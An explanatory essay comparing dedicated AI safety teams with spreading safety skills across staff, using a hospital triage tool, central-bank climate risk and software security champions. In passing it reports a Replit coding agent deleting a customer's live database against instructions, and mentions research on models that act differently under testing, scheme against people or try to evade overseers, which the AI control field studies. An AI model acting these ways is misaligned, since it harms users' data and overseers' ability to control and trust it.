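# Should AI Safety Be Everyone's Job or a Specialist's? Evidence from Climate Risk, Software Security and AI Companies

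## What is being divided, and the main ways to divide it

AI safety competence is the knowledge and skill needed to recognise, test for and reduce harm from AI systems, from routine failures to catastrophic ones. Companies that build AI need it, and so do the hospitals, banks and government offices that use it. An organisation can keep this competence in a dedicated team that works full-time on one kind of risk, or mainstream it by making safety part of the ordinary work of every unit or profession. There are also several mixed arrangements. Software companies have faced the same choice over security, and central banks over climate risk.

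### One tool, five sets of decisions

Emergency departments sort arriving patients by urgency, a step called triage. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI triage tool that three emergency departments in one US health system introduced between 2021 and 2023. (Some of the paper's authors work for the diagnostics company Danaher.) The tool uses data that nurses already collect: age, sex, how the patient arrived, vital signs, the main complaint and existing medical problems. It estimates how likely the patient is to die in hospital or need intensive care, to need emergency surgery, and to be admitted at all. It then converts these probabilities into a recommended level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. A high enough risk of critical care or emergency surgery produces a 1 or 2, and the probability of admission guides the choice among 3, 4 and 5.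 The recommendation appears within seconds, with a short explanation, and the nurse can choose another level.

Patients at levels 1 and 2 go first, while those at levels 4 and 5 commonly go to a fast-track area. Nurses put 35.4% of visits at levels 4 and 5 in the 180 days after each site introduced the tool, up from 23.9% before. If the tool underrates a seriously ill patient, that patient may end up in an area meant for minor complaints.

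Suppose another hospital buys a tool of this kind. The hospital is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or products without having trained the underlying model. The developer makes the first safety decisions when it chooses which outcomes to use as a measure of urgency, which past patients to train on and where to set the thresholds. Those choices can introduce errors that no single nurse would notice. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), cites analyses of algorithms for sepsis and other risks. Models trained on skewed historical data may underestimate the danger to non-white patients, so staff receive fewer alerts about them.

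A hospital's procurement lawyer never sees a patient but determines what the hospital can later find out about an AI tool. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, a paper on the governance of clinical AI, recommends contract terms that require the vendor to announce changes affecting performance and give access to its version histories and audit logs, along with a right to pause the tool or return to an earlier version. A checklist from the law firm Morgan Lewis, *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026), adds indemnities for wrong outputs and limits on the vendor's use of patient data to train models.

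A software engineer in the hospital's IT department connects the tool to the patient records. If a blood pressure reading lands in the wrong field, the model may still return a normal-looking number between 1 and 5. Joyce and colleagues therefore want every tool, even one supplied by a vendor, to have an internal "technology owner". Some of this work will become a legal duty in the European Union. According to *The AI Act* (2025), a commentary in a radiology journal, deployers of high-risk systems must check their input data against the developer's specification and keep logs for at least six months.

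A triage nurse has about three to five minutes to classify a patient, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, a qualitative study. In that time the nurse decides whether to accept the triage level an automated system recommends, and afterwards whether anything about the recommendation was odd enough to report. A known hazard is automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions.

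The regulator decides how much outside scrutiny the tool must face. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device and exempts the rest. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of FDA slides for industry, lists four conditions for the exemption. One is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Software for urgent decisions is less likely to meet this condition, because a person in a hurry cannot properly weigh other information. Software that detects sepsis from patient data and raises an alarm fails this condition, among others. A triage recommendation would probably have trouble meeting it too.

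In the EU, the answer depends on what the tool does. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples on the AI Act, classes as high-risk a system that ranks emergency patients without clinically assessing them. A tool that does assess them would generally count as a medical device, and most medical devices that use AI are also high-risk. Amendments now in force set different starting dates for the two routes, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed uses, such as ranking patients, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety law.

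A routine software update affects all five. If the vendor raises the threshold for level 2, the developer knows about it, and the contract determines whether the hospital does. The engineer may see only a new version number. The nurse may or may not notice that patients with chest pain are being assigned level 3. The regulator learns of the change if the law requires a filing or someone reports an injury.

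### Four kinds of competence

The people in this case need different knowledge, and a plan to "train everyone in AI safety" could refer to any of four things.

General awareness is knowing that AI systems fail, roughly how they fail, and which questions to ask in one's own role. The American Hospital Association (AHA) gives an example from the AI committee of a health system called NCH. A clinician there may ask whether a tool affects clinical judgment, and an ethicist whether it could worsen disparities in care. The compliance officer asks whether patients need to be told, and the IT specialist asks where the data flows. None of these questions requires understanding the model's mathematics.

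The ability to spot and escalate a problem is more specific. It means recognising that a particular output looks wrong, and knowing whom to tell and how fast. The tool that Levin and colleagues describe has no input for how a patient looks. A nurse who knows this will give less weight to a reassuring 4 when the patient is grey and sweating. Staff also need somewhere to send their reports. Duke Health has added an AI flag to its ordinary patient-safety reports, and when someone uses it, an AI clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual review.

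Testing a system means designing a check that would reveal a failure nobody has noticed yet. For the triage tool, a tester might run the model on the hospital's past patients, compare the triage levels it assigns with what happened to them, and repeat the comparison for each age and ethnic group. Before launch, the tester would set the error rate at which the hospital will switch the tool off. This work takes statistics, some programming and enough clinical knowledge to tell a harmless disagreement from a dangerous one.

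Researchers who work on the models themselves study why AI systems behave as they do and develop new ways to make them safer. For general-purpose models, this includes studying whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested, or working out what its internal computations represent. A hospital has little reason to employ such a researcher, but it depends on the results of this research whenever it buys a product built on one of these models.

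| Kind of competence | Rough time to acquire | Who could plausibly hold it |
|---|---|---|
| General awareness | A few hours, with refreshers | Anyone whose work touches AI, including managers and board members |
| Spotting and escalating a problem | A few days of training on a given tool, then some weeks of use | Regular users of the tool; staff who handle incident reports |
| Testing a system | Several months to two years, on top of a technical or scientific background | Evaluation staff, some engineers, auditors, technical staff at regulators |
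| Research on the models | Three to six years or more | Researchers at universities, government institutes and frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) |

The times are estimates, and training in this area has no settled length. *The AI Act* notes that formal education often still leaves AI out, so hospitals have to judge for themselves what level of knowledge is enough and for whom. Knowledge of a particular tool also goes out of date when the vendor adds functions. The four kinds are not levels that everyone works through in order. An experienced triage nurse will probably catch a bad recommendation sooner than a machine-learning researcher.

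### Five arrangements

Central banks have published some of the clearest descriptions of how to organise work on a specialist concern. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) is a group of central banks and financial supervisors that work on climate risk. Its *Guide for Supervisors* (2020) defines two of the five arrangements below, the dedicated team and the hub and spoke.

A dedicated team, which the guide calls a "dedicated unit", works full-time on the risk, is the main source of expertise on it and coordinates work on it across the organisation. In the hospital, this might be an AI safety office of four people. They test each tool before launch, investigate each reported event and keep the list of tools in use. Other departments send them the paperwork and wait for an answer.

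Embedded specialists also work on safety full-time, but within the team that builds or runs the product. They go to the team's meetings and see designs while they are still easy to change. The head of that team usually sets their priorities. The emergency department's digital group might employ a safety analyst this way. Some of the health systems that Joyce and colleagues describe do something similar for incident review. They place an AI expert in the patient-safety process to examine any report that may involve a clinical AI tool.

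The hub-and-spoke model combines a small full-time central team, the hub, with part-time contacts in other departments, the spokes. In the NGFS version, the hub owns the strategy and coordinates the work. A spoke can be several people, who will probably work on it part-time, and everyone meets perhaps three or four times a year. In a hospital, a two-person hub could write the test methods, while contacts in emergency medicine, radiology and pharmacy apply them in their own departments and refer any problems they can't resolve to the hub. Central banks, including the Bank of England, have used the model for climate risk.

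A champion is a member of an ordinary team who takes on a specialist concern alongside their main job. The arrangement is best known from software security, where a developer on each team looks out for security flaws in that team's code. Champion programmes often have a central team behind them, and the line between a champion and a spoke can blur. Roughly, a spoke represents a department to the hub, whereas a champion works on the team's own daily choices. In the hospital, the champion might be a triage nurse who reads the vendor's update notes and shows colleagues what has changed. (Joyce and colleagues use "champion" for the person who owns a tool on the clinical side, which is a different job.)

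Under full mainstreaming, all staff handle AI safety as part of their existing jobs, and nobody has a dedicated AI safety role. The nurses' annual training covers the triage tool, the lawyers' standard contract has a clause on updates, and the engineers' release checklist has a line on input data. The committee that reviews accidents asks about AI as routinely as about medication. Someone has to write these requirements first, but line managers then enforce them along with everything else.

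Organisations do not always fit one of the five. At Bryan Health, one of the white paper's examples, a central workgroup decides which proposed AI tools need full review. Five subgroups (clinical, IT and security, legal and compliance, quality, data analytics) have each written a 12-question assessment on their own area, and the workgroup combines the answers into one risk profile. An organisation can also treat the kinds of competence separately, for instance by mainstreaming general awareness while a dedicated team does the testing.

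### Reach, depth, dilution and independence

Reach is the share of relevant decisions that someone competent looks at. Depth is the chance that this person finds a serious problem if there is one. If serious problems are spread evenly over decisions, the share of them that an organisation catches is reach multiplied by depth.

An invented example shows how reach and depth trade off. A hospital makes 200 decisions a year that bear on AI safety, including purchases, updates and changes of settings, and 20 of them contain a serious problem. A specialist team has time to examine 50 decisions and finds 80% of the problems in them. Its reach is 0.25 and its depth 0.8, so if the problems are spread evenly across the decisions, it catches a fifth of them, or 4. If ordinary staff with some training instead look at all 200 decisions and find 20% of the problems, they also catch 4, though perhaps different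 ones. The even spread is a strong assumption, because specialists who can tell in advance which decisions are risky will examine those first and catch more than 4.

Dilution is the loss of attention, skill or accountability when an organisation spreads a duty over many people. In the example, the 20% would fall if staff skimmed the checklist on busy days or forgot their training. Accountability can also be lost if everyone shares in approving the triage tool and nobody in particular answers for it. One cause is diffusion of responsibility, in which people tend to do less when others could also act. Joyce and colleagues recommend naming the people who answer for each tool and reassigning the duty when one of them changes jobs.

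Independence means that a checker's reporting line, pay and budget don't depend on the people whose work they check. While reach and depth affect whether anyone finds a problem, independence affects how frankly they report it, since a person who finds a fault in their own manager's project has reasons to understate it. An embedded specialist can be partly independent, for example by reporting to a safety director elsewhere in the organisation while still receiving a bonus that depends on the product's launch. For hospitals, Joyce and colleagues propose that one team deploy a tool and a separate governance team oversee it, with no shared members if possible.

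### Three levels

All of this has so far concerned a single organisation, where an employer can assign the duty, pay for it and move people around.

Professions face the same question. Nurses, engineers and lawyers each work for many different employers, so a profession that wants its members to have some competence uses degree courses, licensing exams, codes of conduct and continuing education. Governments choose between creating one expert body for AI and building some expertise in every existing regulator, and must also consider how much ordinary citizens need to know. The US already splits oversight of clinical AI among several offices. Depending on what a tool does, it may fall to the FDA, the civil rights office of the Department of Health and Human Services, or the federal office for health information technology.

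An answer that works at one level may not work at another. A large teaching hospital may be able to staff its own testing team, but if every hospital in the country tried to, they would compete for the same people. Joyce and colleagues report that many health systems lack the expertise to anticipate the risks of clinical AI, and warn that limited access to skilled staff could widen the gaps between them. At the level of a profession, a licensing board can require every new nurse to learn about automation bias, but it cannot give a hospital someone with the authority to switch the triage tool off.

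## The arguments for spreading AI safety skills and for concentrating them

People who want to work on AI safety are often told to join one of the few companies that train the most capable models. Emile Delcourt, a cybersecurity professional at a software company, argues against this advice in *Don't just aim for Frontier Labs* (2026) and wants every organisation that adopts AI to have someone directly responsible for its safety and security. Delcourt calls the opposing view the "factory-gate fallacy", the belief that safety is finished where the product is made. A hospital acting on this belief would buy a triage tool and leave its safety to the vendor.

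### The factory-gate argument

Delcourt starts from the work of Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in complex systems. Leveson argues that most of these accidents happen because nobody adequately controls how the parts of a system interact, and often no single part has broken. Suppose a hospital's triage model is accurate, its patient-record software works as designed and its nurses follow their protocol. Patients can still be harmed if the software passes on an hour-old blood pressure reading and the model treats it as current. The model's developer is unlikely to find this problem in its own tests, because that combination of model, software and protocol exists only in that hospital. Delcourt concludes that an organisation can verify safety only where the system runs.

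That goes further than Leveson's theory. Her 2004 model of how institutions control hazards has one branch for development and another for operation, and control can fail in either. A developer who gives the AI model no field for recording when a reading was taken makes the accident more likely, and the nurses cannot add that field themselves.

The essay's next premise is that organisations drift. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described in 1997 how working practices become more dangerous without anyone deciding that they should. Managers try to cut costs, staff try to save effort, and a shortcut that causes no accident becomes normal. A hospital might start by having a second nurse check every patient at levels 4 and 5, then only those who arrive at night, and eventually none. Delcourt argues that only someone inside the organisation who knows enough to recognise the change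 can catch it in time. The vendor sees the data that reach its model but does not know that the second check has stopped, and customers tend to resent a vendor who comments on how they work.

But insiders also drift into unsafe practice. The nurses who could notice the missing check have got used to working without it, so Rasmussen's account supports outside inspection as much as local skill.

Delcourt also draws on a 2015 economics paper by Daron Acemoglu and two co-authors, which showed that a densely connected financial network absorbs small shocks well but spreads large ones. Organisations that share AI models, vendors and data are connected in a similar way, so a fault in one popular model could disrupt thousands of deployers at once. Delcourt infers that the model's developer cannot manage this risk alone. That seems right, but neither can skilled staff at each deployer. A hospital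 can keep a manual triage procedure ready for such a failure, but it cannot know how many other hospitals depend on the same model. A regulator or the developer could find that out.

The last premise is the best supported: a model's risk arises at the point of use. Delcourt takes it from SR 11-7, guidance that US banking regulators issued in 2011, which makes each bank answer for the models it uses even if a vendor built them. Two hospitals can install the same triage tool after the same tests and face different dangers. If the tool sometimes underrates chest pain, the error matters more where the wait for a doctor is four hours than where it is twenty minutes. (Delcourt adds that aviation, medical devices and other older safety-critical industries also place duties on the operator.)

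One of the essay's examples supports the argument but also shows a limit to it. In July 2025 an AI coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a customer's live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. The customer had sensibly told the agent to change nothing without permission, but an instruction in plain language does not prevent an agent from acting. Delcourt blames a lack of skill on the part of both the customer and the platform. But Replit made the fix, separating development databases from live ones, and a change like that can protect even customers who would not have known to ask for it.

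Delcourt would match staffing to the number of people an organisation's AI affects. Below 1,000 people a week, one part-time owner is enough, provided that this person can halt the system and get a second opinion. Between 1,000 and a million, the organisation needs a named function with full-time staff. Above a million, it needs an owner, a separate validator and internal auditors. Delcourt also wants broad internal training, because product and operations staff make many decisions that a risk team never sees. The proposal spreads skills across organisations but keeps dedicated staff in the larger ones, so it falls short of full mainstreaming.

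The essay draws support from *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard. Barak expects that by the time an AI can do superhuman safety research, AI will already be at work in high-stakes settings, because capabilities improve unevenly and many companies compete. He therefore rejects a plan that some people in the field have hoped for, in which a company would build an AI that does expert research, have it work out how to make AI safe, and only then deploy powerful systems.

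He also doubts that one brilliant idea will solve the problem. He compares AI safety to computer security, where defenders rely on several imperfect layers of protection, some before release and some after. These layers take time to build. In 1996, researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a widely used method for checking that data has not changed. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used MD5 in 2020. An AI that finds software flaws also helps little if nobody has built a secure way to distribute the fixes.

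These are good reasons to begin now and to keep working after release. Barak does not say who should employ the people who do this work, though, and several of his examples are work for the model's supplier. He thinks detecting dangerous use matters more than refusing dangerous requests, because an attacker has to get past refusals only once but has to avoid notice on every query. The company that serves the model is usually the one that sees those queries. A commenter on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong thought that this kind of misuse was a tiny part of the risk and that detection was mainly valuable for catching an AI that schemes against people. Much of that work also falls to the developer.

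### Work that has to happen close to the model

Some career advice supports concentration. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours concludes in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) that some safety jobs at these companies are probably among the most valuable anywhere. Staff there may have stronger models, more computing power, better tools for experiments and more information than they would outside. Someone who writes the rules for releasing a model works beside the people who must follow them. These valuable jobs also include information security, since a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run it without the developer's safeguards.

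Bilal Chughtai wrote the post *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* shortly before joining a frontier developer's safety team. Chughtai argues that company access helps greatly with testing whether a new model has dangerous capabilities and whether the safeguards against them hold. It also helps with research on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it, and on methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, increasingly needs large amounts of computing power.

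A hospital that rents a model over the internet can do almost none of this, because it can send inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect the weights or compare versions from different stages of training. Outsiders can do part of this work on models with openly published weights, but not on models whose weights developers keep private.

Chughtai also argues that outside research improves a model only if someone at the developer reads it, finds it convincing and acts on it. Inside the company, researchers' managers are supposed to make the case for using their work, although Chughtai warns that this does not always work. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, developers have less time to adopt outside research.

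Delcourt draws the opposite conclusion from short timelines. He argues that organisations in a hurry hand control to AI faster than they learn to supervise it, so deployers need skilled people more urgently. Chughtai worries that the next model will be unsafe, while Delcourt worries that people are already using existing models badly. Someone choosing between the two kinds of job has to decide which failure would do more damage and which an additional person is more likely to prevent.

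The argument for concentrating AI safety skills is strongest when the harm would be catastrophic. Suppose a new model could substantially help an attacker make a dangerous pathogen. The most important safeguards come before release, when the developer can test for the capability, remove or block it, and protect the weights, which nobody can recall once they leak. A hospital with excellent AI staff cannot control how a stranger uses the same model elsewhere.

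Delcourt accepts this and calls the case for concentration "not just defensible but mandatory" for such risks. No number of skilled deployers could replace refusals built in during training, capability tests or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). But Delcourt doubts that developers can solve the problem by hiring, and thinks the world needs models without these capabilities.

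This concession matters because a reader who believes that rare catastrophes account for most of the expected harm from AI can accept all of Delcourt's premises and still send the best specialists to work on frontier models. A reader who expects most harm to come from many ordinary failures in hospitals, banks and offices will want those specialists at the organizations that deploy AI. The premises from Leveson and Rasmussen cannot settle which reader is right, because they describe how accidents happen, not how much of the total harm each kind causes.

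The balance between spreading and concentrating safety skills may also shift. Anton Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that the worst risks currently seem to emerge from the most safety-conscious organisations, because only they have models above a certain threshold of danger so far. He expects developers with weaker security, and people with bad intentions, to catch up. As they do, safety teams at a few leading companies will cover a smaller part of the problem. Governments and security agencies would then have more to do, though hospital staff would not be an obvious substitute for those teams against a pathogen.

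Expertise can also be concentrated outside the companies. Chughtai points out that government AI safety institutes and the non-profits Apollo Research and METR also test models for dangerous capabilities, and that outside bodies can openly dispute a company's decision to release a model. Chughtai also thinks most promising research programmes began outside the frontier developers. A recent example is AI control, which the non-profit Redwood Research pioneered. It looks for ways to use a model safely even if the model is trying to evade its overseers.

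80,000 Hours recommends many of the same outside employers and has serious reservations about the companies. Most jobs at the companies speed up the development of systems that could cause extreme harm. High pay and like-minded colleagues can also make it harder to judge the risks clearly, or to leave. Specialists who move to an outside institute avoid some of these problems and gain independence, but they may lose some depth. Outsiders also usually get less access, and governments cannot match the companies' salaries.

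### Are people scarce, or paid posts?

If few people can do AI safety work well, spreading them over thousands of deployers would leave each deployer with almost no skilled help. Delcourt denies that such people are scarce, arguing that the field's training programmes turn away most of their applicants, so the shortage is of funded posts.

Other writers seem to contradict each other, and sometimes themselves, but their claims can all be true if many people apply for safety jobs and few can do them. Chughtai's post says that AI safety is short of talent, and also that far more people want to join frontier safety teams than the companies can hire. 80,000 Hours thinks that high salaries and fast hiring suggest a real shortage, and that some safety roles are very hard to fill. The programmes' own figures allow a partial check of this explanation.

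MATS, a full-time research fellowship with a mentor for each participant, publishes the most detail about its admissions. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, according to an analysis by MATS (2026). About 600 reached the final stage and about 120 received offers, or 5.5% of applicants. SPAR, which matches applicants with mentored research projects, is easier to enter. In autumn 2025, it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 20% of those who applied to three to five. *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* estimates that another mentored fellowship accepts 3.5% of applicants.

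The totals overstate the number of people left without a place, because many people apply to several programmes. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the pseudonymous applicant yeedrag (2025) reports applying to both SPAR and MATS and spending 22 hours on the MATS application. Applications also cluster around famous mentors. SPAR's projects each drew between five and 249 applications in autumn 2025.

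The MATS waiting list is better evidence of a shortage of posts than the low acceptance rate, which does not show whether the people turned away could have done the work. MATS made 120 offers and put about 63 other applicants on the list, each of whom at least one research group had ranked. With more money and mentors, MATS could perhaps have expanded the cohort by half before it had to admit people whom no group had chosen. No group had ranked the other 2,000 or so applicants.

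Some of the 2,000 were probably good enough, because selection is noisy. In three earlier MATS cohorts, information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on a coding test that helped decide who got in had almost no relation to how well people then did. These figures cover only people who were admitted, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. At SPAR, every project turned Yeedrag down at first, which surprised two mentors who had interviewed them. Yeedrag got a place only after contacting the organisers.

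Other findings support the view that talent is short. MATS concluded that its applicant pool limits the quality of its cohorts more than its selection method does. Deep training also takes too much of experts' time to train staff for every hospital and bank. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists 100 mentors for 120 fellows, and the year before there were 57 for 98. MATS says about three-quarters of fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months after the 12-week summer programme.

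A lack of willing mentors does not fully explain the limit, since 115 people applied to be mentors in summer 2025, according to MATS's *Summer 2025* page. MATS has also added an autumn cohort to train more people, and now runs three cohorts a year. Even so, the number of people trained is small compared with the number of deployers. MATS has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021, and Anthropic's own programme has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, while the United States alone has roughly 6,000 hospitals.

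Delcourt anticipates this comparison and grants that organisations using AI may outnumber specialists by a hundred to one or more. Delcourt answers that only those whose products or services reach hundreds of thousands of people a year need specialists now. Delcourt believes existing talent could staff these organisations but doesn't say how many there are, so the claim is hard to check.

A more basic problem with using acceptance rates here is that MATS trains researchers, while a hospital mostly needs someone who can test a triage tool on its own patients, along with nurses who know when to distrust it. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. A hospital might do better to retrain a statistician from its quality department than to hire someone who narrowly missed a research fellowship. The rejections are therefore weak evidence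 of whether hospitals could fill such posts, or how many they would fund.

Delcourt makes a more useful distinction elsewhere in the essay, drawing on a 2026 piece by Abbey Chaver about AI infrastructure security. Perhaps a few dozen people do fundamental work on protecting model weights and the systems that train and run models. That expertise is scarce, which is a reason to concentrate it. Securing AI agents in everyday use requires many more people, with less specialised skills, and Delcourt thinks the obstacle is that employers have not paid for them.

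### When specialists catch more, and when everyone does

Suppose an organisation could afford either a specialist team or training for all its staff, but not both. The option that would catch more harm depends on how the harm is spread across the organisation's decisions. An invented example shows how large the difference can be.

A firm makes 10,000 decisions a year that involve AI. Ten specialists review 50 decisions each, or 500 in total, and catch 80% of the harm in them. Trained staff see all 10,000 and catch 15% of the harm.

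If harm is spread evenly, the specialists' 500 decisions contain 5% of it. The specialists catch 80% of that, or 4% of the total, while the staff catch 15% of the total. Together they catch 0.04 + 0.15 − (0.04 × 0.15) = 0.184, or about 18%, where the subtracted term is the harm that both groups catch. This assumes that the staff are as likely to miss a problem the specialists overlook as any other.

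Now suppose that 200 of the decisions account for 60% of the harm and that the firm can identify them in advance. These might be purchases of new systems, or approvals for an AI agent to move money. The specialists review all 200 and use their other 300 reviews on the remaining 9,800 decisions, which account for 40% of the harm. They now see 60% + (300 ÷ 9,800 × 40%), or about 61% of the harm, and catch 49% of the total. The staff still catch 15%. Together the two groups catch 0.49 + 0.15 − (0.49 × 0.15), which is about 57%.

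Both parts of that assumption matter. If the 200 dangerous decisions exist but look like all the others, the specialists have to pick at random, and on average they are back to 4%.

| How harm is distributed | Specialists | Trained staff | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all decisions | 4% | 15% | 18% |
| 60% in 200 decisions that the firm can identify | 49% | 15% | 57% |
| 60% in 200 decisions that nobody can identify | 4% on average | 15% | 18% on average |

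The specialists prevent more harm than the staff once the 500 decisions they choose account for more than 18.75% of the harm (0.15 ÷ 0.8). Those decisions must be nearly four times as risky as the average one. A firm that already sends large purchases and new permissions through a known approval step can probably pick out decisions that risky.

The assumption of independence makes less difference. Specialists may well catch everything that the staff would have caught in the decisions they both see. The staff would then help only with the decisions that specialists never see, and the combined figure in the second row would fall from 57% to about 55%.

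Training all employees could take about as much labour as the specialist team provides. If the firm has 2,000 employees and each spends eight hours a year on AI safety, that comes to 16,000 hours, roughly what nine or ten people work in a year.

Frontier developers are closest to the second row of the table. They make a small number of decisions about training and releasing major models, they know in advance when these decisions are coming, and much of the catastrophic risk may depend on them. People with deep expertise should review these decisions. A hospital faces both foreseeable decisions and problems that can arise at any time. It knows months ahead that it will buy a triage tool, but an outdated blood pressure reading, or a nurse's growing habit of accepting whatever triage level appears on the screen, could turn up on any shift.

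Ordinary staff can also help the specialists decide where to look. In the earlier example of a firm where nobody can identify the 200 dangerous decisions in advance, suppose that trained staff learn to flag half of them. They also raise 400 false alarms, on decisions no riskier than the rest, and reviewing everything they flag takes all the specialists' time. The specialists now see about 32% of the harm and catch 25% of all the harm, up from 4%. Staff catch 15% themselves. Together, the two groups catch about 37%, twice what they catch when the specialists choose at random.

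## Security champions in software companies

Many software companies already ask ordinary staff, usually developers, testers or software architects, to help a few specialists decide where to look for security problems. These staff are known as security champions. Most of the figures on them come from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a project that has recorded companies' software security practices since 2008.

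### Why a central team is not enough

Developers greatly outnumber the people whose full-time job is to check their work. Synopsys' *BSIMM Trends & Insights Report* (2022) covers firms with over 410,000 developers and nearly 11,900 "security professionals", or about one for every 35 developers. But that total includes champions, who have other jobs. The central security teams had only 3,342 members, according to Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023), which works out at one for every 122 developers. (Black Duck is the new name of the Synopsys business that runs BSIMM.)

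Development teams at Visma, a large Norwegian software company, manage themselves and are mostly too small to include a security specialist, which gave the company a further reason to look beyond a central team. In an account published by the Agile Alliance (2020), Visma explains that rules imposed from above would not have suited such teams, so it tried to make security part of their routine.

Developers also tend not to think about security until somebody raises it. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed 182 people about code review, in which developers read a colleague's changes before they go into the product. Nine mentioned security when asked what problems they look for. When asked about security directly, 111 said they always consider it, though some were probably describing what they thought they ought to do.

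Laboratory experiments give similar results. *Software security is your highest priority. Do your developers know that?* (Ryan, Roedig and Stol, 2026) describes a series of experiments in which students, freelancers and professional developers wrote code to store passwords. Asking them to do it securely raised the odds of a secure solution by up to 30 times, and had a much larger effect than the choice of software library. The tasks were artificial and left out the pressures of a real team. Still, a champion may prevent some flaws just by asking "is this secure?" at the right moment.

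### Choosing and training a champion

Some companies put one or two champions in each product group. Others choose them to cover each technology or region, according to Black Duck's guide to security programmes.

A company must also decide whether to appoint champions or wait for volunteers. OWASP's *Security Champions* follows a company with more than 15 development teams over four years. (OWASP is a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security.) Champions were volunteers, and some teams ended up without one. Those teams may well have needed one most, since a team with no volunteers probably thinks least about security. Appointing champions ensures that every team has one, but some appointees may have no interest in the job.

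In training, champions learn the central team's basic methods. The encryption company cryptovision (2025) lists several in slides it published from a talk on champions. In threat modelling, the champion works out how an attacker could misuse a design before anyone builds it. Penetration testing means attacking one's own system, with permission, to find weaknesses. Champions also learn to handle "secrets", the passwords and keys that programs use to reach other systems and that developers sometimes leave in the code by mistake.

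A single course will not suit every champion. Ryan and colleagues surveyed developers who used 73 programming languages between them, each with its own weaknesses. Someone who works on a phone app needs different examples from someone who works on a payment system. Companies that buy one standard course for all their champions save money, but the champions then have to work out how it applies to their own code.

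### An ordinary week

In an invented example, a team of eight builds an online booking system for clinics. The team plans a feature that lets patients upload documents. Its security champion asks who could misuse the feature and gets a check on file types and a limit on who can open the files added to the plan. SAFECode's *Putting a Face to Software Security Champions*, a guide from an industry group, makes this one of the champion's main duties, along with looking at code from outside suppliers.

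On Tuesday, a scanner that reads code without running it produces 40 warnings, most of them false alarms. *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (2021), a review of research on building security into fast-moving software teams, reports that telling real flaws from false alarms takes some security knowledge. The champion finds three real flaws and shows colleagues how to fix them.

On Thursday, the champion reviews a colleague's change to the booking form. The new code puts whatever the patient types as an address straight into a database command. An attacker could get the database to run a command by typing it instead of an address. This is an injection flaw, one of the best-known kinds in software, and the fix is to check or neutralise the text first. Before Friday's release, the champion confirms that the code has passed the central team's required checks.

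The champion calls the central team when a problem is too hard, or too big for one team. The file-upload feature might need a new way of encrypting documents, which an amateur should not design. The injection flaw might come from a component that 30 other teams also use. Or the product manager might want to release on Friday with one of the three flaws still open. Under SAFECode's guide, champions can take such problems to both the security team and management. Otherwise, the champion would have to argue alone with the product manager, who sets their priorities.

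The central team should also initiate contact with champions. DZone's *Building Security Champions* suggests regularly asking them what they are working on, what comes next and whether they need help. It also advises the team to stay calm if the answer is alarming, presumably so that champions keep answering honestly.

*Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* reports that programmers are less likely to see a champion from their own team as an outsider who slows them down. But being part of the team also makes the champion somewhat less independent. A champion who blocks a release will be sitting next to the people who worked late to finish it, and the product manager may write the champion's next appraisal.

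### How much time it takes

The time expected of champions varies widely. SAFECode recommends making the role a primary responsibility, ideally full-time or nearly so, though someone who works full-time on security inside a product team is really an embedded specialist. In the company that OWASP followed for four years, champions met for two hours every two weeks. A champion whose role is limited to such meetings may have little time to sort scanner warnings.

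Security champions can contribute many hours in total even when each spends little time on security. Suppose a firm has 800 developers in teams of eight, with one champion in each team, and six central security staff. If each of the 100 champions spends four hours of a 40-hour week on security, together they contribute 400 hours a week, compared with 240 from the central team. If each spends only one hour, they contribute 100.

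Champions also take up specialists' time. If each of the 100 needs half an hour of advice or training a week, the central team will spend 50 hours a week on them, about a fifth of its time. The team will also hear about flaws it would previously have missed. Champions are therefore unlikely to let a company shrink its central team, at least at first.

### The BSIMM records

*Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, by Weir, Migues and Williams, is the most detailed analysis of how this works across many firms. They used 322 BSIMM assessments of 211 companies from 2008 to 2020. For each assessment, security consultants interviewed about 20 people and recorded which of 121 security activities the company carried out well enough to earn credit. Weir and colleagues classed 73 of these as work for the central team, such as writing security standards or training developers.

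The median company had 800 developers, six central staff and no champions. Even so, companies with more security people carried out more central-team activities. The table gives the correlation between the number of these activities and several measures of size, on a logarithmic scale, across about 190 assessments since 2015. The last column gives the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation between assessments that each measure accounts for.

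| Measure | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Central staff and champions together | 0.69 | 48% |
| Central staff alone | 0.56 | 31% |
| Developers | 0.49 | 24% |
| Developers per security person, counting champions | 0.25 | 6% |
| Developers per central staff member | −0.14 | 2% |

(The article puts the share for the first row at 69%, but that is the correlation itself, before squaring.)

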